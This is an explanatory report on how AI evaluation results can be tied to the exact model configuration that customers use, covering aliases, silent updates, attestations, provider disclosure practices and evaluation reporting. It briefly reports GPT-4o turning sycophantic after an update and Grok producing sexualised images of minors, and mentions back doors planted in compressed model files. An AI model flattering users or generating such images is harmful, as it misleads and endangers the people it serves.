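# Linking AI Evaluation Results to Published Model Disclosures Through Attestations

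## What is being linked, and why would anyone need the link?

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a description of the model with results from safety and capability tests. The company's staff ran some of the tests, and outside specialists may have run others. Customers, regulators and researchers then treat the results as evidence about the model they are dealing with, often months later and without having seen the tests. They have good reason to do so only if records connect each published result to the test that produced it, and that test to the model now in use.

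A *disclosure* is a document that a developer publishes about a model or a deployed system: a model card, a longer system card, or a transparency report required by law. An *evaluation report* describes what an evaluator tested, how, and with what result. The *evaluator* is whoever runs the test, and a third-party evaluator is independent of the developer. An *attestation* is a signed statement by a named party that something is true of an identified thing, for instance that a certain laboratory ran a certain test on a certain file.

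*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced model cards, proposing that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses and test results. The template already had a field for the model version, so that readers could match a known bug to the right version.

Suppose the developer of a model called Tern 2 writes in its system card that the model refused 98.2% of harmful requests in a test by an outside evaluator. The evaluation report describes 500 requests for help with crimes, of which the model refused 491. The evaluator has signed a statement that the report is its own work. A bank reads the system card, likes the figure and buys access to Tern 2 for its customer service. Does the 98.2% apply to what the bank has bought?

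### What a model name stands for

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights file and a large enough computer can run the model. The bank does not have this file. Like most business customers of the leading developers, it sends requests to the provider's machines over an *API* (application programming interface, a channel through which one program calls another), and each request includes a model's name.

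Such a name may refer to a *snapshot*, a fixed version that the provider promises not to change, or it may be an *alias*, which the provider can point to a new version. Suppose `tern-2` is an alias and `tern-2-2026-03-10` is a snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 2026 describes two real aliases. `gpt-5.6` routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`, and `chat-latest` points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI changed the model behind `chat-latest` on 24 June and again on 6 August. A name's form doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, but `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is itself a snapshot.

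Even a snapshot can change in behaviour. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a given name will stay the same, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, occasionally with minor differences in behaviour. A safety classifier is a separate filter that screens requests or answers, and it may matter as much as the weights in a test of refusals. The useful unit is therefore the *configuration*, meaning everything that shapes a served model's behaviour, including the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider or customer places before each conversation), the filters, the tools, the settings and the serving software.

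Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) state the problem formally in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. Let *i* be a model name and *c* the circumstances of a request, such as its time, user and region. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration that the request reaches. The name is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. A claim about the name is "bound" in *C* only if the name resolves to some configuration and is stable there. For example, `tern-2` might be stable throughout March but not over the half-year. It might even be unstable within a single afternoon if the provider is testing a new filter on a tenth of its users.

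On this account, the sentence "Tern 2 refuses 98.2% of harmful requests" makes two claims: that some configuration of the model refused that share on some day, and that people who request Tern 2 today get that same configuration. Either claim can be false while the other is true, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which one is wrong.

Ristea and Mavroudis illustrate this with an episode from April 2025, when users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the change to a training update, which it withdrew within four days. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

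### Two traditions of attestation

Accountants were signing attestations long before software existed. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, defines the roles. A *responsible party* is responsible for some subject matter and ordinarily makes an *assertion* that the subject matter conforms to chosen *criteria*. A practitioner, who must not take on the responsible party's role, gathers evidence and reports either on the assertion or directly on the subject matter. In the Tern 2 case, the developer is the responsible party, the model's behaviour is the subject matter, and the 98.2% is the main claim in the assertion.

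The criteria are the rules for what counts as a refusal, and they have to cover unclear cases, such as when the model declines a request and then supplies half of the forbidden recipe anyway. Under the PCAOB standard, criteria must be precise enough that competent people applying them would ordinarily get materially similar measurements, and an accountant should turn down work where they are too vague for that. An evaluator whose graders disagreed about a fifth of Tern 2's answers would have trouble meeting such a rule.

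ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, is broader about who may sign. It defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". Attestation is called *declaration* when the product's provider issues the statement and *certification* when an independent body does. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as the provider.

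Software engineers mean something narrower and more mechanical, and two tools make it possible. A *digest* is a short code that a hash function computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, according to the glossary entry for *message digest* from NIST, the American standards institute. Two people who each hold a copy of Tern 2's weights can therefore check that their copies match by comparing a few dozen characters instead of hundreds of gigabytes. The bank has no copy of the weights, so it cannot compute a digest itself. If the provider sends it one, the bank has to take that on trust too.

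A *digital signature* ties a message to a signer. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) write in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes to data, authenticate the signatory, and give the recipient evidence to convince a third party that the signatory really did sign. A valid signature does not show that the message is true, because false statements can be signed too.

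SLSA's *Software attestations*, documentation from a project on software supply chain security, combines the two tools. Each attestation has a *subject*, the file or files it concerns, usually identified by digest; a *predicate*, whatever the signer asserts about them; and a signature, which shows only who made the attestation. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the scheme to AI models. Each signed claim includes the digest of one model file, so nobody can present the claim as being about another file. SLSA warns against confusing these attestations with *remote attestation*, in which trusted hardware signs a report of what software it runs.

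Neither tradition alone gives the bank what it would want, which is a competent and independent party's judgement in a signed record that identifies the exact configuration. An auditor may examine Tern 2 carefully but sign an opinion that identifies it only by name, and the developer can reassign that name next week. A software attestation can identify the exact weights and still carry a worthless result from an evaluator whom the developer controls.

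### The chain as five questions

A *binding* is a checkable tie between a claim and the exact configuration it is about. The full series of bindings from the served model back to the evaluation is the *chain of custody*, a term that Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, borrow from the handling of evidence. For a result cited in a disclosure, the chain comes down to five questions:

1. Which configuration did the evaluator test?
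2. Did the test run as the report describes?
3. Who vouches for the result?
4. Does the disclosure report the result faithfully?
5. Is the tested configuration the one that customers reach now?

The answer to any of these questions can be bad for the bank even if the line in Tern 2's system card stays exactly the same.

Developers often give evaluators access to a model before its release. Suppose the evaluator tested Tern 2 in February, and the developer then trained it for three more weeks to make it more helpful. The 491 refusals would then come from a version that no customer has used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes a prompt about whether the results came from a version other than the released one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*,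 argue that a finding should hold only for the version, components and uses that the evaluator assessed, and never for a model family or brand. By that standard, the name "Tern 2" is too loose, because it covers both the version tested in February and the one released.

The test may also have differed from its description. The evaluator's script may have sent each request three times and kept the safest answer, even though the report describes a single attempt. With single attempts, the count would have been 455 of 500, or 91%. Or the evaluator may have completed four runs and reported only the best. A reader can't detect either discrepancy from the report. Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that show a computation is correct without revealing its inputs) are attempts to provide evidence of how the test was run without exposing the model or the test questions.

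The phrase "an outside evaluator" in the system card could mean a government institute with weeks of access or a contractor following the developer's script. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that system cards sometimes mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, and that developers sometimes leave out their names. Often there is no outside evaluator to name. Under the rules of the twenty jurisdictions covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the party under evaluation usually conducts the evaluation itself. A developer's own result may be sound, but the bank should know who is vouching for it.

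Suppose a highly respected evaluator runs a flawless test. The report says the model refused 491 of 500 requests (98.2%) when the user asked once, and 402 of 500 (80.4%) when the user kept rephrasing over several turns. The developer copies the higher figure into the system card and omits the lower. Every signature on the report remains valid because nobody has altered it. Only someone who can obtain the report and compare it with the card will notice the omission, which is one reason a disclosure should point to the report itself and not just name the evaluator.

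The last failure can happen even if nobody made a mistake at the time of publication. In June the provider points `tern-2` to a new snapshot, or keeps the snapshot and loosens a filter that had been blocking too many innocent questions. Either change makes the 98.2% out of date, even if the provider had a good reason for it. If the provider gives no public notice, Abraham and Bucknall would call this a *silent update*. They use the term for changes to filters or routing rules even when the weights stay the same.

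People who download a model and run it themselves avoid the provider's updates, but they tend to run a *quantised* copy, in which someone, usually not the original developer, has compressed the weights by storing each number less precisely. A signature on the original weights does not cover that copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded collections of such files in one popular format, of which 198 qualified for the study. None of the 198 recorded enough about how the publisher had made the files for a stranger to rebuild them bit for bit from the record alone. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four collections, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. A publisher can also sign the compressed file, but Liu and Tsai point out that someone who has planted a back door in it can sign it just as validly.

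### Who relies on the link

A *relying party* is anyone who acts on an attestation, and what breaks when the chain breaks depends on what that party was doing.

Customers use evaluation results to choose a model and to justify the choice. Brundage and colleagues expect credible outside audits to spare businesses and public agencies from assessing each model themselves, which many lack the expertise to do. An audit may also help if Tern 2 later harms one of the bank's clients, because the bank can show that it relied on a recognised independent assessment when it adopted the model. That defence is much weaker if the assessment covered a different configuration.

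A regulator has to decide whether a developer kept its obligations and, after an incident, whether it has fixed the fault. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the fix. Without that information, a regulator can establish that something went wrong with a model of a given name, but has little to test the fix against.

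Researchers need the link to repeat a result. Suppose a university group sends the same 500 requests to `tern-2` in September and counts 470 refusals, or 94%. The original evaluator may have made an error, the group may have graded more strictly, or the model may have changed. Some of the gap may also be chance, since models can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The group would have to firmly identify both configurations to rule out some of these explanations, or even to say that the two percentages disagree.

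Insurers want to price the harm a model might do, and some currently exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could supply the standardised risk data that underwriters lack, and let them offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. But a policy may run for a year, and they say an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that each finding include the assumptions it rests on and lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds. An insurer covering the bank would then learn in June that the March figure for Tern 2 had expired, rather than finding out when the first claim came in.

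## Do today's disclosures identify the model that was tested?

Today's disclosures mostly do not identify the exact model that was tested. Developers publish long accounts of their testing, but they usually refer to the tested model by a name that covers several versions, so readers may be unable to tell which version produced a result. Developers also give outsiders almost no way to check which version a customer is using.

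### When a name is good enough

A safety claim about a named model is bound, in the sense that Ristea and Mavroudis proposed in May 2026, only if the name keeps leading to the same configuration. Their full definitions also allow for names that lead nowhere. With *I* as the set of identifiers, such as model names, and *S* as the set of configurations, a *resolution* is a mapping

*r* : *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

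which takes each identifier either to a configuration or to ⊥, a symbol for nothing at all. Retired names lead to ⊥. OpenAI's list of model IDs, for example, gives 10 August 2026 as the shutdown date of `gpt-5.2-chat-latest`, and after a shutdown the name no longer leads to a model.

A hosted name can lead to different places on different occasions, so the definitions use *r*(*i*; *c*), what the name *i* reaches on occasion *c*, and a context *C* made up of such occasions:

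stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds if there is one *s* in *S* ∪ {⊥} such that *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*.

A claim φ about *i* is bound in *C* if stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥.

The condition that *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥ excludes retired names. A retired name is stable because it leads to nothing every time, but that leaves nothing to check a claim against.

Suppose φ is the claim that Tern 2 refuses 98.2% of harmful requests, *i* is `tern-2`, and *C* is every request the bank will send between April and September. If the provider points `tern-2` to a new snapshot in June, the name reaches one configuration in May and another in July, so the claim is unbound. It would be bound if *C* covered only April and May. The bank could avoid the June change by using the dated name `tern-2-2026-03-10`, but if the provider loosened a filter in July, that name would also reach a different configuration.

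Some kinds of names can be reassigned more easily than others. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of Git, a system that programmers use to track versions of their code. Git computes the name of each saved version from its contents, so that name cannot come to refer to anything else. Programmers can also attach a tag such as `v1.4` to a version, but the tag stays on that version only because people agree not to move it. A branch name is meant to move, so that it follows the newest work. A model alias is like a branch name. The name of a dated snapshot is more like a tag, because it refers to the same model only as long as the provider keeps its promise not to change it, and customers cannot see whether the provider has kept that promise.

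The definitions require someone to judge which changes to a model matter. A name counts as unstable when it leads to more than one *materially* different configuration, and *S* is meant to contain only differences that bear on the claims in question. Moving Tern 2 to newer servers, for example, may not affect refusals. At present, the provider is usually the only party that can see such changes.

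### Two names that moved

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone using GPT-4o throughout that week would have encountered the old model, the new model, the new model with a changed system prompt, and then the old model again, all under the same name. Some people may have encountered the new model earlier, because OpenAI had tested it on a small group of users before the launch.

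A test result for "GPT-4o" from that week is of little use without the day, and perhaps the hour, of the test. The problem was not confined to that week, since OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes had included too little about what changed. Its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, refers to the restored model only as "an earlier version".

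OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates from then on. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for 22 January 2026 describes a new system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The model's name stayed the same, though, so anyone who cites a test of GPT-5.2 Instant from that month still has to give the date.

The name "Grok" seems to have referred to different things depending on the user, the point of access and the date. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports on lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November. According to Virginia, the developer, then called xAI and now SpaceX Super Intelligence, opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. After a backlash in January, it stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. X, the social platform through which many people use Grok, also announced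 changes meant to prevent edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through a standalone app and website. The developer says it acted promptly to tighten its protections.

If Virginia is right, a paying user on X, a non-paying user on X and a visitor to the standalone site could have reached three different configurations on the same day, all called Grok. Whether the company had "fixed Grok" would then depend on the user's account type and which product they used. The context *C* therefore has to include both, as well as the date.

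The public record gives a regulator little help with this. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), which announced a formal investigation on 26 January, refers to "Grok's functionalities" and gives no model version. The Commission may not have needed one at that stage, because the law requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, and it was investigating whether X had done so. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports under that law mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. Grok comes in three variants, and Vergnolle argues that X should have included it because it is either part of X's service or a related system. As of early December 2026, the investigation was still open.

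xAI did publish a model card for Grok 4.1, with tests of malicious use in several languages. But since it remains unclear which version made the images, a reader cannot tell whether that card describes the system at fault.

### A fingerprint that changes too often

With each answer, OpenAI's API could return a short code called `system_fingerprint`, which was more specific than a model name. The documentation said it identified the configuration of the servers behind the response, and OpenAI advised developers to treat a change in the code as a sign that the system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis considered it the most detailed identifier any provider supplied, and they tested whether it could link a claim to a configuration.

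Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 responses, 11,600 for each of six OpenAI model names. Two of the names were aliases and four were dated snapshots. They sent the requests in batches of 100, roughly two batches a day for each name. Every request had the same prompt and settings, including a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, which reduce randomness in the answers. All came from one account in the United States at one internet address. The code can depend on a user's settings as well as on OpenAI's servers, so with everything on the user's side held fixed, any variation in the code had to come from OpenAI.

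| Model name requested | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4o` (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

No model name came close to having a single fingerprint. The May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was the most consistent, but two of its responses picked at random from the whole period would have had the same fingerprint less than a fifth of the time. A dated name also helped less than one might expect, since the August 2024 snapshot returned almost as many different fingerprints as the alias `gpt-4o`.

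OpenAI has not published exactly what determines the codes. A new code could mean new weights, but it could also mean that a request went to a different kind of machine or that server software had been updated. Ristea and Mavroudis counted the codes but did not report whether the answers differed, so their figures do not show that the models' behaviour changed. They conclude that dated names do not lead to a consistent serving configuration. That follows if every difference between servers makes a different configuration, but it is less clear if only material differences count. They also describe this variation as noise that a good method for testing a model from outside has to tolerate without mistaking it for a change of model.

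Still, a customer with a large enough catalogue of codes might have been able to work out which snapshot an alias was reaching. No code appeared under two different snapshots, and the aliases shared most of their codes with a snapshot. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation said it pointed to, and `gpt-4.1` shared 156 of its 223 with the April 2025 snapshot.

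Such codes are not enough to link a disclosure to a served model. Suppose Tern 2's provider returned codes like these and the evaluator copied one into its March report. The bank would soon see a different code and would not know whether the change was important. It would have to either order a new test at every change, so that testing never ended, or ignore the changes and miss the one that mattered. OpenAI has also deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

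### What nine providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, examines the documents of nine companies that serve their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, records of changes, retirement of old models and the link between safety tests and served versions. Four more questions apply to the study's seven *hosts*, companies that run models from several developers for their own customers.

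Only public evidence counted, meaning documentation, terms of service and what an ordinary developer could see through the API. One person did all the scoring and recorded a source, a date and a quoted passage for each score, producing more than 270 rows of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not independently rescore the companies. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

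The totals mix many things together, and the individual counts are more telling.

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names a pinned snapshot as the one it tested | 1 |
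| Lets an outsider trace an API response to its evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a particular model version | 0 |

A provider can do the things near the top of the table by writing more about its tests. The numbers fall sharply for items that require the provider to connect the tests to something a customer can request. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence against the idea that providers simply fail to test seriously. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, is more than two hundred pages long.

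The counts come from a single rater. The zeros are probably the most reliable, because the study included a search for counterexamples to each one in documentation, archived pages and appendices. The intermediate counts depend more on judgement. The paper gives the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions as four in one place and three in another. Meta's API was also closed to general users for part of the study, which limited what anyone could check.

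The zero for tracing a response to its evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the question. The scoring guide awards the point if an outsider can use public information to connect the model in the API to a particular published evaluation, and Anthropic might have earned it on that reading. But when Abraham and Bucknall explain the zeros, they also ask that outsiders be able to verify that the served weights, system prompt and filters match the tested ones. No provider meets this stricter standard, and the name in an API response isn't enough because the provider writes it. A relying party who isn't willing to take the provider's word needs the stricter standard.

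Suppose an auditor uses `gpt-5-2025-08-07` through OpenAI's API and wants to know how that model did in safety tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives scores for several variants and categories of harm, but it lists them under the names `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` and does not specify which dated snapshot either name refers to. The auditor can guess from the date. Even if the guess is right, the auditor still won't know which rules the model was supposed to follow during the test, because OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service and not to a given snapshot. The auditor could try to repeat the tests, but OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking by competitors.

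Anthropic is the partial exception. From the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, its undated model names refer to fixed snapshots, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. A reader can therefore match the card to one model name in the API. For certain dangerous capabilities, however, Anthropic reported the highest score across several internal snapshots, including versions with the safeguards removed. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst a model might do, but the score may come from a model that Anthropic never released, so it gives readers only an upper estimate for the released one.

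The model behind a chatbot is harder to identify than the model behind an API. None of the seven providers that run both discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using at a given time, and only Mistral includes chatbot changes in the record it keeps for developers. A regulator who sees bad behaviour in a chatbot therefore can't safely infer anything about the API model that businesses build into their products, or vice versa.

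Even a well-kept record of changes may not help someone who relied on an earlier test. DeepSeek's public notes list ten releases over nineteen months under the name `deepseek-chat`. An evaluation that named only `deepseek-chat` could be about any of the ten, unless it also gave the date of the test.

### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI issued system cards in the first days of September, after the scorecard came out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted customers and relaxes some of those safeguards. The results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted, and Anthropic states in each section which configuration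 it tested.

This is better than a family name, because it tells the reader something about the filters as well as the weights. But the card's introduction does not give the names customers would use to request those snapshots. It is also somewhat unclear what Mythos 5.1 is, because one passage describes it as having "more permissive safeguards" and another describes it as having none. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations, which include harmful requests, on Mythos 5.1, but most customers get Fable 5.1, so the results may well understate how often Fable 5.1 blocks dangerous biology requests. Finding out by how much would require testing Fable 5.1 itself.

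Anthropic engaged some outside evaluators to test "different iterations" of the model, for example with harmlessness training (training to avoid harmful answers), without it, or both. Their findings can be useful for judging what the model is capable of, but findings from a version without harmlessness training are not about the model customers can buy. For each external result, a reader has to look up which iteration the evaluator tested.

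OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is easier to match to the API than the GPT-5 card was, because OpenAI's API reference lists `gpt-6-astra` as a model ID. But the card's opening chapters, which cover the model's training and many of its safety tests, do not identify a dated snapshot, and readers cannot tell from an undated name alone whether it will always refer to the same weights.

Test conditions also vary within the card. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without the system-level safeguards that customers would encounter, to make sure that the model's own behaviour was good enough. It tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on. Both choices are reasonable, and OpenAI discloses them, but a bank that compared a refusal figure from each set of tests would still be comparing two configurations of the same model.

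OpenAI warns that the card's comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, and may differ from the scores it published then. So a model can have one safety score in its own card and another in its successor's, and the reader cannot be sure how much of the difference comes from testing a later version of the same model and how much from changes to the test.

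OpenAI has also revised the card since publishing it on 3 September, and it lists the changes in a log at the top. On 22 September, it replaced GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of tests about health, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. It noted the same day that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations. Anyone who quoted the health scores in mid-September used numbers that OpenAI later withdrew, and would have to return to the card to see the change in the log. A citation of a system card therefore needs a date, as a citation of a model does.

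### The same name at another host

So far, the example has assumed that the bank buys Tern 2 directly from its developer. Many businesses instead use a model through a host such as Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure, often because they already keep their data there. The context *C* must then include the host. Abraham and Bucknall found that the same model name could refer to noticeably different things at different hosts.

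Filters are one reason the same model can behave differently on different hosts. Azure applies content filtering by default to the OpenAI models it serves, which OpenAI's own API does not do. If the evaluator had tested Tern 2 through the developer's API and the bank used it through a host with an extra filter, the bank would probably see more than 98.2% of harmful requests refused. It might also see more refusals of innocent questions, such as those about money laundering rules, and nothing in the system card would have indicated this.

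Numerical precision also matters, because a host may serve a quantised copy to save memory and money, which can change the answers. Together AI, a host of openly released models, publicly states that it serves OpenAI's `gpt-oss-120b` in a compressed format called MXFP4. Groq, another host, serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI published this information for each model. The other six could presumably publish it too, since they must know which precision they use.

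Developers and cloud providers also retire the same model at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it on Bedrock until 10 September. Cohere retired a version of its Command R model in September 2025, but Amazon served it until August 2026. A researcher who wanted to repeat an old test of Claude 3 Haiku in the summer of 2026 could have used Amazon's version. The result would count as a repetition only if Amazon's configuration matched the one in the original test, which the researcher could not confirm from the model name alone.

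One host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a digest computed from the deployment itself, and keeps older versions available under their own hashes. Git identifies saved versions of code in the same way. An evaluator can record the hash on the day of the test, and someone else can use it to request the same deployment a year later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample. They argue that because a working business already uses such identifiers, the general lack of them is due to choice rather than a technical barrier.

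The argument is persuasive as far as naming goes. A developer that keeps its weights secret could publish a digest of them without revealing them. The digest would commit the developer to a definite claim, and if the system card and the API documentation gave different digests for Tern 2, anyone could point out the mismatch. But the bank could not use the digest to confirm what is running, because without the weights it would still have to trust the host to run the model the digest refers to.

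Separate digests for the weights, the system prompt and the filters would let the bank see which part of Tern 2 had changed since March and decide whether a test of refusals still applied. A single digest of the entire configuration, including the server software, might change as often as OpenAI's fingerprints did, and customers would learn to ignore it. A digest of the weights alone would stay the same even if the developer rewrote the system prompt or loosened a filter.

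## What must an evaluation report state before a disclosure can rely on it?

A developer can cite an evaluation only as precisely as the evaluator recorded it. If the evaluation report omits the tested version or the test conditions, the developer may be unable to recover them when writing the system card months later. In 2025, two well-known scores, one for a Meta model and one for an OpenAI model, showed readers how much these details matter.

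### The Llama 4 that people could not download

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. That version, `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, was not the one Meta had released. Fine print in Meta's materials described it as "optimized for conversationality", according to a Verge article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

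The news site TechCrunch was the first to report the difference. Two days after the release, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers in those comparisons as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, although the differences in rating between models on the list can be small.

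A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid them, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had submitted the model under an accurate name. What Meta left out was that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Then in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them.)

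A careful reader of the announcement could have noticed the word "experimental", but could not have known how that version differed from the released version or how much lower the released version would be rated. The report therefore has to name the tested version and state how it relates to the released one.

### Two scores for o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 the following April and got about 10%. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had attributed the higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power on each answer. OpenAI's December results also included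 a lower score that roughly matched Epoch AI's.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes several possible reasons Epoch AI gave for the gap. OpenAI might have used more computing power or a better *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. The problems may also have differed, since Epoch AI used a February 2025 set of 290 and OpenAI may have used a November 2024 set of 180. If the later set contained all the earlier problems, this difference can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on the later set means 29 solved problems, and even if all 29 were among the original 180, the score on those would be only 16%.

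A further explanation came from the ARC Prize Foundation, an outside organisation that had tested a prerelease version of o3. It said the public o3 "is a different model" tuned for chat and product use, and that every released tier was smaller than the version it had tested. The foundation's earlier result therefore applied to a model that customers never received. It could warn readers of this after the release, but only a new test could show how much the difference mattered.

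OpenAI's smaller o3-mini gives a better idea of how much the test setup can matter. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two scores for that model at high reasoning effort. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a tool for running Python code. Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold, and suggested much the same reasons for the gap as it had for o3. It added, "We lack full insight into their methods." With a fuller report from OpenAI, Epoch AI could have tested those explanations.

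The same benchmark name can also refer to more than one version of a test. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a major update to FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from May and July are therefore not directly comparable, and if a report gives only the name "FrontierMath", readers cannot tell which version was used.

### What the evaluator of Tern 2 would have to write down

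These cases suggest a minimum list of contents. Suppose two of the earlier problems occurred in the running example, so that the evaluator tested Tern 2 in February, before three more weeks of training, and its script sent each request three times and kept the safest answer. An adequate report might contain the following.

| Item | Entry for Tern 2 |
|---|---|
| Version | Version of 16 February 2026; not identical to the released `tern-2-2026-03-10` |
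| Safeguards | Safety training complete; the provider's input filter switched on |
| Prompts and tools | One English message per request; no system prompt, web search or other tools |
| Effort | No attempt to rephrase refused requests or get round the filter |
| Attempts | Three per request, safest answer kept: 491 of 500 refused. First attempts only: 455 of 500 |
| Scoring | Two human graders; a refusal followed by partial help counts as a failure |
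| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 96.6% to 99.0% for the first count, and 88.2% to 93.2% for the second |
| Evaluator | Name, relevant expertise and earlier work of this kind |
| Access | API only, for ten days; no access to the weights |
| Funding | Fixed fee from the developer, which also chose the evaluator |

The bank would read the 98.2% quite differently with this table beside it.

The intervals come from a standard formula for proportions and indicate how far the count might have differed by chance if the evaluator had drawn another 500 requests of the same kind. They don't account for a grader's mistakes or for the three weeks of further training, so even a narrow interval doesn't show that the result holds for the later version.

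### The tested version under STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns requirements like these into a reporting standard with 28 criteria. The standard covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies gave feedback on it. A grader gives a report one point, half a point or no points on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, and most of it would suit a refusal test.

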